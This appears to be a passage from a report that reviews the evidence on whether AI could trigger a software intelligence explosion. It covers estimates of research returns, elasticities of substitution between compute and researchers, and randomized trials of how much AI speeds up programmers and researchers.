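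Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation for the whole US economy, because even if each product runs into diminishing returns, the economy could avoid them by inventing new products, as when electricity followed steam. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold and TFP growth has fallen by a little under half, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

If researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), research productivity is δ A^(−β), so it falls by β% when technology improves by 1%. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is about 3.1 for the US economy, so r is 1/3.1, or about 0.32.

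If ideas are getting harder to find, β is positive, but r can still be above 1. Chip density kept growing at about 35% a year while research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, so research effort must have grown by about 6.8% a year. Dividing 35 by 6.8 gives an r of about 5, so the standard example of research getting harder has very high returns. Chip progress still didn't explode, because people did the research and denser chips did not produce more people.

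The value of 5 for r also depends on measuring progress by transistor count. If a chip's usefulness grew only with the square root of its transistor count, r would be about 2.5. Modeling a feedback loop requires a measure of technology that rises in proportion to the research the technology can do, and nobody has such a measure for AI.

### The economy-wide estimate

A simple way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. If both rates are constant, R^λ A^(−β) must be constant too, so λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. From 1948 to 2014, US TFP grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, which gives an r of 0.27.

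Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted the full equation to the same data, allowing for random fluctuations, and got an r of about 0.25. They also found little evidence in the data that research affects TFP. Researchers and TFP rose together so closely, with a correlation of 0.974, that 67 years of data provide about as much information about λ and β separately as three unrelated years would. The best-fitting λ is 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. At the usual significance level, they could not reject a λ of zero, which would mean that extra researchers make no difference.

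The estimate of one-third relies on the assumption that this kind of research spending drives TFP, though hardly anyone believes that research makes no difference. TFP is also a poor measure of ideas, because it rises when workers move to better-run firms and can fall for years, as it did in the United States between 1976 and 1983. The economists' models therefore use a measurement of r that is weaker than their agreement on one-third suggests.

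### Estimates for software

Software progress is easier to define. A program that gets the same result as last year's with half the computing power is twice as efficient.

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for Stockfish, an open-source chess program that its developers updated frequently between 2013 and 2024. Chess programs have Elo ratings, as human players do, and doubling computing speed raises Stockfish's rating by about 99 points. Erdil and colleagues used this relationship to convert Stockfish's past ratings into a record of its efficiency, which jumped in 2020 when the developers added a neural network. Their estimate of r is 0.83, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.12.

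No comparable record exists for AI models, only estimates of the average speed of progress. Davidson and Houlden estimate that r is 1.2 for computer vision, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, compared how fast efficiency doubled in several areas of software with how fast research effort grew, and estimated that r is between 1 and 4.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of published papers to measure research effort. They started with wide assumptions about λ and β, narrowed them using the data, and estimated r at 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Only the range for language models is entirely above 1.

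Ho and Whitfill then tried a different measure of research effort for language models, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. In continuously compounded rates, where 0.69 means doubling every year, OpenAI's spending on compute grew by 1.3 a year, its staff by 0.85 and the efficiency of language models by about 1.1. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of about two-thirds, roughly its share of OpenAI's research budget. Research effort then grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 a year, and r, the growth in efficiency divided by the growth in research effort, is 1.1/1.15 = 0.96. Counting only staff would give 1.3. The estimate for language models can range from just below 1 to almost 2, depending on what is counted as research effort.

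| Area | Estimate by | Measure of research effort | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Bloom and colleagues | research spending divided by pay | 0.32 | |
| Chess | Erdil and colleagues | work on chess software | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | work on computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
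| Language models | Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI figures | staff and compute | 0.96 | |
| AI models | Tadepalli | staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

All the central estimates for software are well above the estimate for the economy. This is decent evidence that software research has better returns than research in general. It is much less clear whether those returns are high enough for an explosion, because most of the ranges include 1.

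### Tadepalli's calibration

The last row comes from Tadepalli, whose model requires AI to improve fast enough in both efficiency and capability. The efficiency condition is r > 1, and Tadepalli estimates r by dividing one growth rate by another.

Tadepalli takes a weighted average of four published rates of efficiency growth and gets 0.92 a year, which means that the work AI does per unit of compute grows about 2.5-fold each year. To measure the growth of research effort, Tadepalli uses staff numbers since the release of ChatGPT. Staff grew at a rate of 0.85 a year at OpenAI and 0.88 across AI companies, so the baseline is 0.86. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives 1.07, which means that doubling all the research ever done would make AI 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed to keep progress steady.

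Estimating the capability condition takes more steps because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year. Some of this growth came from increases in training compute. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software, which amounts to 0.89 a year.

To convert a longer horizon into a larger share of research work, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. The task lengths in METR's tests suggest that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. The human share of research therefore shrinks at a rate of about 1.16 a year. If σ between research tasks is 0.61, the value in Epoch AI's GATE model, the capability ratio is 1.16/(0.39 × 0.86), or about 3.5. This ratio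 also has to be above 1, so capability seems to be improving more than fast enough.

This second ratio is uncertain because the 60% comes from just 15 tasks longer than four hours. The longest took people 18.5 hours, whereas research projects can take months. Including tasks of one to four hours lowers the figure to 30%. The capability ratio is then about 1.4, or below 0.8 with Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3.

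To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with a random value for every input.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The 49% is the share of simulations that meet both conditions when the inputs vary over ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence. It is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Other reasonable ranges would give a different share, and a shortage of compute for experiments, which the model leaves out, could prevent an explosion in many of the simulations that meet both conditions.

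The simulations are more useful for showing which measurement matters most. Knowing exactly how fast AI's efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the variance in whether both conditions hold, while knowing all five other inputs exactly would remove 24%. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress meet both conditions, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

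### Estimates of efficiency progress

Tadepalli's four sources give estimates of efficiency progress that differ more than tenfold. The last column below shows what r would be based on each source alone.

| What the source measures | Growth rate | Yearly factor | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to run a model that gets a fixed score on a science test | 1.17 | 3.2 | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to train a language model to a fixed standard | 0.99 | 2.7 | 1.15 |
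| Compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard | 0.92 | 2.5 | 1.07 |
| Training improvements that help at any scale | 0.09 | 1.1 | 0.10 |

The first measure gets half the total weight because it is closest to the input the model uses. The number of AI researchers a company can run on its chips depends on how much compute it takes to run a model, not how much it takes to train one. But this estimate relies on the prices of a few open-weight models, which anyone can download, over about a year and a half. Raw prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen far faster, between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Much of that fall came from cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and companies using more compute in training so the model is cheaper to run.

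The other estimates of r for AI use training efficiency. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that nobody knows whether research has similar returns on the two measures. It adds that a proper estimate would combine them. The rates in the table are at least similar, at 1.17 for running a model and 0.99 for training one.

The low estimate of 0.09 comes from experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more as models get bigger contributed a factor of about 2,700, and all other changes combined contributed a factor of only 2.6. The main example of a scale-dependent change is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which saves a lot of compute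 in large training runs but relatively little in small ones.

If most efficiency gains are of this kind, companies achieved them partly by buying more chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a handful of such innovations may account for much of the measured progress, and that most software progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. In a software intelligence explosion the number of chips is fixed, so AI researchers could not count on larger training runs to make old ideas more valuable. They might still find new ideas that work well at the current scale, so the 0.09 is probably too pessimistic a forecast.

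Tadepalli's simulations hardly reflect this disagreement. They vary efficiency growth mostly between 0.42 and 2.02, a range based on the uncertainty each source reports about its own estimate, not on the differences between sources. Values as low as 0.09 therefore almost never occur. Dropping the source of the 0.09 estimate would raise the average to 1.08 and r to 1.26. A single judgement about innovations that depend on scale can thus move r from clearly above 1 to far below it.

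### Measures of research effort

Staff numbers are a crude measure of research effort. Whitfill and Wu collected them for four AI companies but could not separate researchers and engineers from sales or operations staff. This does not bias the estimate of r if the mix stays constant. But if a company hires salespeople faster than researchers after launching a popular product, total staff grows faster than research effort and the estimate is too low.

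The companies also use ideas from outside. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a way of linking the layers of a network that came largely from computer vision and is now common in language models. Counting outside researchers would probably raise r, because their numbers have grown more slowly than the staff of the leading companies. Tadepalli cites growth of about 23% a year for research and engineering staff across the sector. Using that in place of 0.86 would raise r from 1.07 to about 4.4. That is surely too high, since many of these people do work that never helps the leading models, but the right number could be well above 1.07.

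Faster recent hiring may lower the estimate of r further. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth gives an accurate r only if both rates have been steady for a long time. When hiring speeds up, cumulative research at first grows more slowly than staff numbers, so the ratio understates r. Tadepalli also compares growth over different periods, using staff growth since late 2022 and efficiency growth from sources of which the most important covers April 2024 to November 2025.

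Leaving out compute biases the estimate in the other direction. AI companies gave their researchers many more chips for experiments during these years, so an estimate based on staff alone overstates the researchers' contribution to discoveries that needed those chips. Tom Davidson of Forethought has said that it is very hard to separate the contributions of researchers and compute when both rise together. Including compute in research effort, as in Ho and Whitfill's second estimate, only partly solves the problem, because compute would stop growing in a software intelligence explosion. If σ between compute and researchers is 1 and compute has a weight of two-thirds, r has to be above 3 for progress to accelerate. None of the central estimates for AI in the table above is that high, though the threshold is lower if researchers can substitute for chips more easily.

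### Applying past returns to AI researchers

Even a perfect estimate of r would describe only human researchers in a period when their numbers roughly doubled every year. Economists developed the idea production function for a whole economy in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill warn that this function may be badly wrong when research effort grows by several powers of ten within a few years. The estimates are also of little use for predicting how abrupt an acceleration would be, because that depends on λ as well as r, and the data can't separate λ from β.

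The estimates treat better software only as a way to run more copies of AI researchers. Later copies would also be smarter, an improvement the data do not cover, and this could make the effective returns much higher than in the past. But Ho and Whitfill note that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than the computing power and efficiency behind it, so measuring progress by intelligence would lower the estimated returns, r.

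Ho and Whitfill think that little more can be learned from existing data and propose experiments instead, such as giving research teams different compute budgets at random and comparing what they discover. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* is more pessimistic about such experiments giving an answer soon, because AI probably can't yet do every part of AI research. In an experiment with today's systems, the tasks that still need people would limit the results, and returns would diminish even if they wouldn't once AI could do every task. A low measured r would therefore be hard to interpret, but a high one would show that AI research can sustain further AI research even while some tasks still need people.

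## Data on substitution between machines, compute and labour

Economists who expect slow growth assume the elasticity of substitution, σ, is well below 1. People who forecast a software intelligence explosion often assume it is about 1 or higher. Both groups can be right, because σ means something different depending on which inputs a study compares.

| Inputs compared | What a low σ means | Estimates |
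|---|---|---|
| Capital and labour | Machines make up poorly for a shortage of workers | mostly 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Tasks in production | The tasks that nobody has automated limit output | 0.3, inferred from the row above |
| Research compute and AI researchers | Extra researchers make up poorly for a shortage of chips | 2.58 or −0.10, depending on how the study counts experiments |

Tadepalli's model requires another σ, the elasticity of substitution between the tasks of AI research. Its value, 0.61, comes from a model of the whole economy.

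### Capital and labour

Many studies estimate how firms respond when wages rise relative to the cost of equipment. If σ is 0.5, a 10% rise in relative wages leads firms to use about 5% more capital per worker. Jones and Tonetti list the main estimates of σ. A meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues (2022) puts the average at 0.3, Young (2025) finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval (2021) find 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing.

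Jones and Tonetti use these figures to justify a σ of 0.3 between tasks. When wages rise, firms can give some tasks to machines and do less of the tasks that still need people. The elasticity between capital and labour includes both responses, while σ between tasks includes only the second. The published estimates are therefore upper limits for σ between tasks.

The estimates may not be far above σ between tasks, though. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that most of these studies cover short periods. If firms had little time to automate anything, the studies measured something close to σ between tasks, and 0.3 is at the low end of what they found. The choice of σ matters because, in the weak-link formula, infinitely productive cognitive work makes the economy 19% richer if σ is 0.3 and 2.6 times as rich if σ is 0.7.

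Studies of longer periods find higher elasticities, and a value of 1 describes long-run growth fairly well. Forethought cites Charles Jones's own 2003 explanation that people eventually invent production methods suited to whatever has become plentiful. This explanation is compatible with weak links, because automation is one such method. People took years or decades to reorganise production, but Forethought expects fast-thinking AI systems to reorganise AI research in days or weeks.

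### Computers

Jones and Tonetti also use computers as evidence that σ is below 1. A desktop computer today is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet the share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing power became so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their income on it despite using vastly more, whereas the share should have risen if σ were above 1.

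As a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) discusses, someone in 1970 who knew how cheap computing would become might well have expected most workers to become obsolete, yet US growth stayed near 2%. One reason Jones gives in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* is that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

The income share is much weaker evidence for the specific value of 0.3. If computers always did the same tasks, their share of income would be proportional to

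(X/Y)^((σ−1)/σ),

where X is computing power and Y is total output. With σ at 0.3, each doubling of X relative to Y would cut the share to a fifth of what it was. If computing power has doubled every two years since 2000, the share should have practically disappeared. It actually fell by 30%, which in this formula corresponds to a σ of about 0.96.

So either σ is close to 1, or computers kept taking over new tasks and the income from these replaced the income lost on old ones. Jones and Tonetti's model implies the second explanation, which is surely part of the truth, since computers now do many tasks they did not do in 2000. The example shows that a very large improvement in one input need not speed up growth, but we can't use it to determine whether σ between tasks is 0.3 or 0.9 unless we also know how many tasks computers took over.

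### Automation and growth since 1950

Jones and Tonetti try to measure that for the whole economy. They split productivity growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement).

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus any growth from other sources. For US business since 1950, total growth is roughly −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 = 1.2% a year. Nearly all this growth comes from machines improving faster than people.

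Firms automate a task when a machine and a person cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves. To measure it, Jones and Tonetti imagine that automation had stopped in 1950. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did but would have taken over no others. The output of the automated tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have been almost zero by 2023, compared with the actual 42%, and further improvements in machines would have added little to productivity. At least 87% of the TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been lost.

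The same exercise gives smaller losses for single industries, partly because the data for most of them start in 1987, so the losses have less time to build up. The losses are 57% for motor vehicles, 50% for retail and for software, and 20% for computers.

All of this depends on ChatGPT's estimates of past automation, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They had considered hiring research assistants to read the literature on each industry instead. Each task on ChatGPT's list had to be something that people could do and firms already did in 1950. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary, but the March 2026 paper has no margins of error.

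They do show how the results change with other assumptions.

| US business since 1950 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth per year, at most | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Machines' yearly advantage over people, at least | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 0.1 points |
| TFP growth lost without further automation, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | no figure given |

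A loss of 134% means productivity would have fallen. The −0.9% in the same column means that for over 70 years people got steadily worse at their tasks, or the economy used its resources less and less efficiently. This is hard to believe, so a σ of 0.5 does not fit well with the rate of automation ChatGPT estimated. If the baseline can't be negative, σ has to be below about 0.26. But if automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, any σ up to about 0.6 would fit. The historical accounts therefore support a low σ only if ChatGPT's estimates are roughly right.

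### Research compute and researchers

None of this evidence comes from AI companies, where the scarce inputs are chips and researchers. Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with one observation per company per year and 27 in total. They assume that each company chooses the cheapest mix of research compute and staff. The elasticity then shows up in how the companies respond to prices:

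ln(research compute per employee) = constant + σ ln(wage / price of compute).

During these years compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their research spending rose. Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers (σ) at 2.58, so companies seem able to replace researchers with compute easily.

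They then count near-frontier experiments instead of compute, as in the second version of their model. The largest training runs have grown enormously, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

A simplified example shows how the same facts can give both answers. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper, wages stay the same, the largest training run becomes 100 times bigger, and each researcher uses 100 times as much compute. A 10-fold fall in price has led to a 100-fold increase in compute per researcher, so σ is 2. But a frontier-sized experiment now needs 100 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 10 times as much. Each researcher still runs the same number of these experiments despite the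 higher price, so σ is 0.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods.

| Sample or method | σ, counting compute | σ, counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe all of these results as similar to the originals. The σ estimate of 0.89 is an important exception, because in their model a σ below 1 practically rules out a software intelligence explosion. But the estimate is too close to 1 for the data to show whether the true σ is above or below 1.

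The data on research compute are the weakest. No company publishes its figure, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a very different estimate, in which final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments used the rest. Using the wrong ratio could distort both results, but only if the true ratio changed over time. The frontier estimate is especially vulnerable because a constant ratio implies that each company's number of frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

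Whitfill and Wu point out that if compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the estimate of σ, but the estimate changes completely. Forethought replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it hasn't.

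Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, suspects that this argument overlooks how large "small" experiments have become. Leading companies now run them on dozens or hundreds of top chips, which is tiny compared with a full training run but may be enough to show which ideas work at scale.

### How well small experiments predict large ones

If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, a fixed stock of chips limits them much less. There is some reason to doubt that they can, because most of the known gains in training efficiency came from changes, such as the transformer, that help more as models grow. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but at small scale they found less than a 100-fold gain.

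Josephson's team reached a similar conclusion. Combining three improvements that help models of any size reduced the compute needed for a small model 3.5-fold, whereas the team credits the transformer with a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale. They also describe multi-query attention, a technique that saves memory. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models that had plenty of memory, so its value was not obvious until models grew.

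But an idea that is useful at large scale can still show promise in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the older design it replaced, using models with fewer than 30 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach one level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Someone could have guessed from this pattern that the advantage would keep growing.

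Newer work suggests that researchers have often done small experiments badly. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and used them to predict the performance of a model with 268 million. The accuracy of the predictions depended mostly on how thoroughly they tuned the training settings, such as how fast the model learns. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no regular relationship between size and performance. With 64 the relationship was clear, and with 256 it predicted the larger model's performance accurately.

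This thorough search takes little compute. If training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the compute for a training run grows with the square of the model's size. Training the smallest model 256 times then takes about 6% of the compute needed to train the 268-million-parameter model once. Lourie and colleagues also used small models to settle where one component of the transformer should go, a question that had taken the field years to answer.

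Small experiments are less dependable for choosing data. In *DataDecide* (2025), researchers trained models on 25 collections of text and compared the collections in pairs. In about 80% of comparisons, the collection that was better for a model with 150 million parameters was also better for one with a billion. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that small models do no better than chance on some tests, so their scores on those tests can't show which approach will help a large model.

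The largest models in all these studies are far smaller than leading models. DeepSeek-V3, a model near the frontier in early 2025, has 671 billion parameters, about 2,500 times as many as the largest model that Lourie and colleagues tested. Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors build up when researchers extrapolate. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out that checking a prediction at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run, which very few organisations can afford.

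Informative small experiments would also not remove the limit in Whitfill and Wu's frontier model. If tests at a thousandth of frontier size are informative, a company can run 1,000 times as many as it could at full size, but that number still stops growing when the stock of chips is fixed. To remove the limit, AI researchers would have to keep learning from experiments at smaller and smaller fractions of frontier size. None of these studies measures whether that fraction is shrinking.

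### Extrapolating from past elasticities

Some people borrow an estimate of the elasticity of substitution (σ) from the rest of the economy because there is no reliable one for AI research. Forethought quotes researchers at Epoch AI who used the figure for American manufacturing, 0.7, to conclude that a software intelligence explosion would end before efficiency improved even tenfold. Forethought replies that if compute and researchers are equally important and compute is fixed, such a σ would mean that unlimited researchers could speed up progress by at most a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

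| σ between compute and researchers | Fastest possible progress (today = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |

At σ = 0.5, trillions of superhuman researchers could only double the speed of AI progress. Forethought finds any limit below a tenfold speed-up implausible, because these researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and make every piece of software more efficient. It concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. This estimate relies on intuition and conversations with AI researchers rather than measurement, and Forethought accepts that a sceptic could simply believe the limit is low.

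Its objection to the borrowed figures is stronger. Studies of σ typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would multiply the number of researchers by many powers of ten. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Even so, Forethought gives only a 10 to 40% chance that better software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year despite compute bottlenecks.

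*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* tries to avoid relying on elasticities estimated in other settings. It describes a hypothetical AI company with the usual amount of compute but a fifth as many employees, who work 50 times more slowly. It argues that anyone who expects this company to make far less progress than a normal one should also expect a company with many more and much faster researchers to make far more progress.

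The comparison works only if gains and losses are roughly symmetrical, and they aren't when σ is low. If σ is 0.5 and both inputs are equally important, cutting the number of researchers to a tenth divides research effort by 5.5, but having ten times as many researchers multiplies it by only 1.8. A sceptic can therefore agree that the slow company would do terribly and still expect the fast one to gain little.

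For the economy as a whole, the dispute is over whether past data can predict the effects of more advanced AI. Machines have taken over a large share of tasks since 1950, and the remaining tasks kept limiting growth. Coey doubts that parameters fitted to those decades will stay the same as AI improves. This is clearly right for the elasticity between capital and labour. Economists measured it while many tasks still needed people, and if machines could do every task, they would be perfect substitutes for workers. But σ between tasks could remain at 0.3 even then, because plentiful software would still not make up for a shortage of food or electricity.

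Better data on AI research may be easier to get. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly giving research teams different amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Doubling may be too small a change to estimate σ. If labour and compute are equally important, twice as many researchers would raise research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5, 41% if it is 1 and 46% if it is 2, and few managers could tell these apart. Ten times as many researchers would multiply research effort by 1.8, 3.2 or 4.3 for the same values of σ. A company could plausibly test this larger increase by using AI agents as the extra researchers.

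## Experiments on how much AI speeds up skilled work

Acemoglu's figure for how much AI saves on labour costs comes from experiments on customer service and writing. A forecast that AI will speed up research needs a similar estimate of how much AI helps researchers. The most dependable way to measure this is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who may use AI or which tasks they may use it for.

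### METR's developer trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial, which METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks took about two hours each. For nearly all of them, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI, which usually meant the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

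In a trial by Becker and colleagues, programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result. Both groups were wrong by nearly the same amount, with the economists predicting a 39% cut on average and the machine learning experts 38%.

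Screen recordings showed that programmers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They knew their projects so well that the AI had little to add. The AI also performed poorly in codebases with over a million lines and conventions that nobody had written down. Becker and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to new projects, unfamiliar code or better AI.

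METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported separate results for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial.

| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
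| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later results are consistent with AI having made no difference. The returning developers' confidence interval barely overlaps with the first trial's, which suggests that AI had become more useful to them, but METR calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

The main problem is that many developers no longer want to work without AI. The trial asks them to do about half their tasks without it, and more of them now refuse to take part. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

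A trial will underestimate how much time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks it speeds up most. For example, a hypothetical developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI cuts three of them to 24 minutes each and saves 4% on each of the other seven. With AI, all ten would take 14.6 hours instead of 20, a saving of 27%. But if the developer submits only the other seven tasks, the trial finds a saving of 4%. As AI improves, developers will hold back more tasks with larger savings, so a trial like this could keep finding a small effect while the real one grows.

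METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds, although only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to say how long each task took. METR is redesigning the study.

### Earlier trials on other kinds of work

Economists often cite older and more positive experiments. The 56% gain that Aghion and Bunel used comes from Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues' *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), in which programmers wrote a simple web server as quickly as they could, some with GitHub Copilot. This result is now mainly of historical interest because Copilot then ran on OpenAI's Codex, which could suggest a function but not carry out a project. Becker and colleagues point out that Codex had probably seen a lot of similar code in training.

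Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* reviews many more studies. Cui and colleagues combined three randomised trials covering nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with AI completed 26% more pull requests (batches of code changes submitted for review). Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software firm that introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 14 to 15% more issues an hour. The least experienced gained 30 to 35%, while the best gained almost nothing. This study compared earlier and later users rather than assigning access at random.

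AI can also make work worse. In an experiment with 758 management consultants, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some of them GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, these consultants worked 25% faster and did better work than those without it, but on a task beyond its abilities they did 19 percentage points worse. Otis and colleagues gave 640 small-business owners in Kenya either a GPT-4 assistant or a business guide for five months, and found that the assistant had no average effect on revenue or profit.

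The largest trial in Imas's review comes from medicine. Gommers and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every scan. With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The AI may have saved so much work because the hospitals changed the whole procedure.

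### Trials on research work

Few trials have tested AI on research itself. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked people to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning and social science papers by running the original code. People took less than half as long with an AI agent. The true speedup was probably larger, because a fifth of the attempts without AI were still unfinished at the three-hour limit, while everyone with AI finished.

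The best AI agents can do this kind of work almost unaided. On a set of 39 similar tasks, the top agent got all of them right and the next four got 97%. People working with AI still had to set up the agent, monitor it and check the results, so an AI that can do nearly all of a task does not necessarily make a person ten times faster at it.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI by giving everyone an AI model. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of their own working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up.

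That is a large gain for a switch from one model to a newer one, but it does not show how much faster people are with Fable 5 than with no AI. METR could in principle compare each new model with the last and multiply the results, as statisticians do with price indices. The task also has an unusually clear goal, because anyone can measure how long a program takes to run, whereas researchers spend much of their time deciding which programs are worth writing.

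Evidence from laboratory work is less encouraging. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared novices who did biology experiments with AI to novices who did them without it. AI made no significant difference to how long they took or how many attempts they needed, though those with AI tended to get through more of the steps. The participants were beginners using models that are now old, so the result is weak evidence about experienced scientists.

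### From a faster task to a faster project

The weak-link argument also applies to one person's work. Suppose AI makes the tasks that take up 60% of a researcher's time ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. A job that used to take 100 hours now takes 40 + 6 = 46, so the researcher works 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the researcher would work only 2.5 times as fast, because the other tasks would still take 40 hours.

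The researcher need not keep doing the same mix of work, though. METR (2026) distinguishes three measures of uplift:

- Uplift on old tasks is how much faster AI makes the work people did before they had it.
- Uplift on new tasks is how much longer the work they do now would take without it.
- Uplift in value is how much more valuable their output has become. It lies between the other two if people choose their tasks sensibly.

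For the researcher in the example, the three measures depend on σ, which here describes how well AI-assisted work can substitute for the other work.

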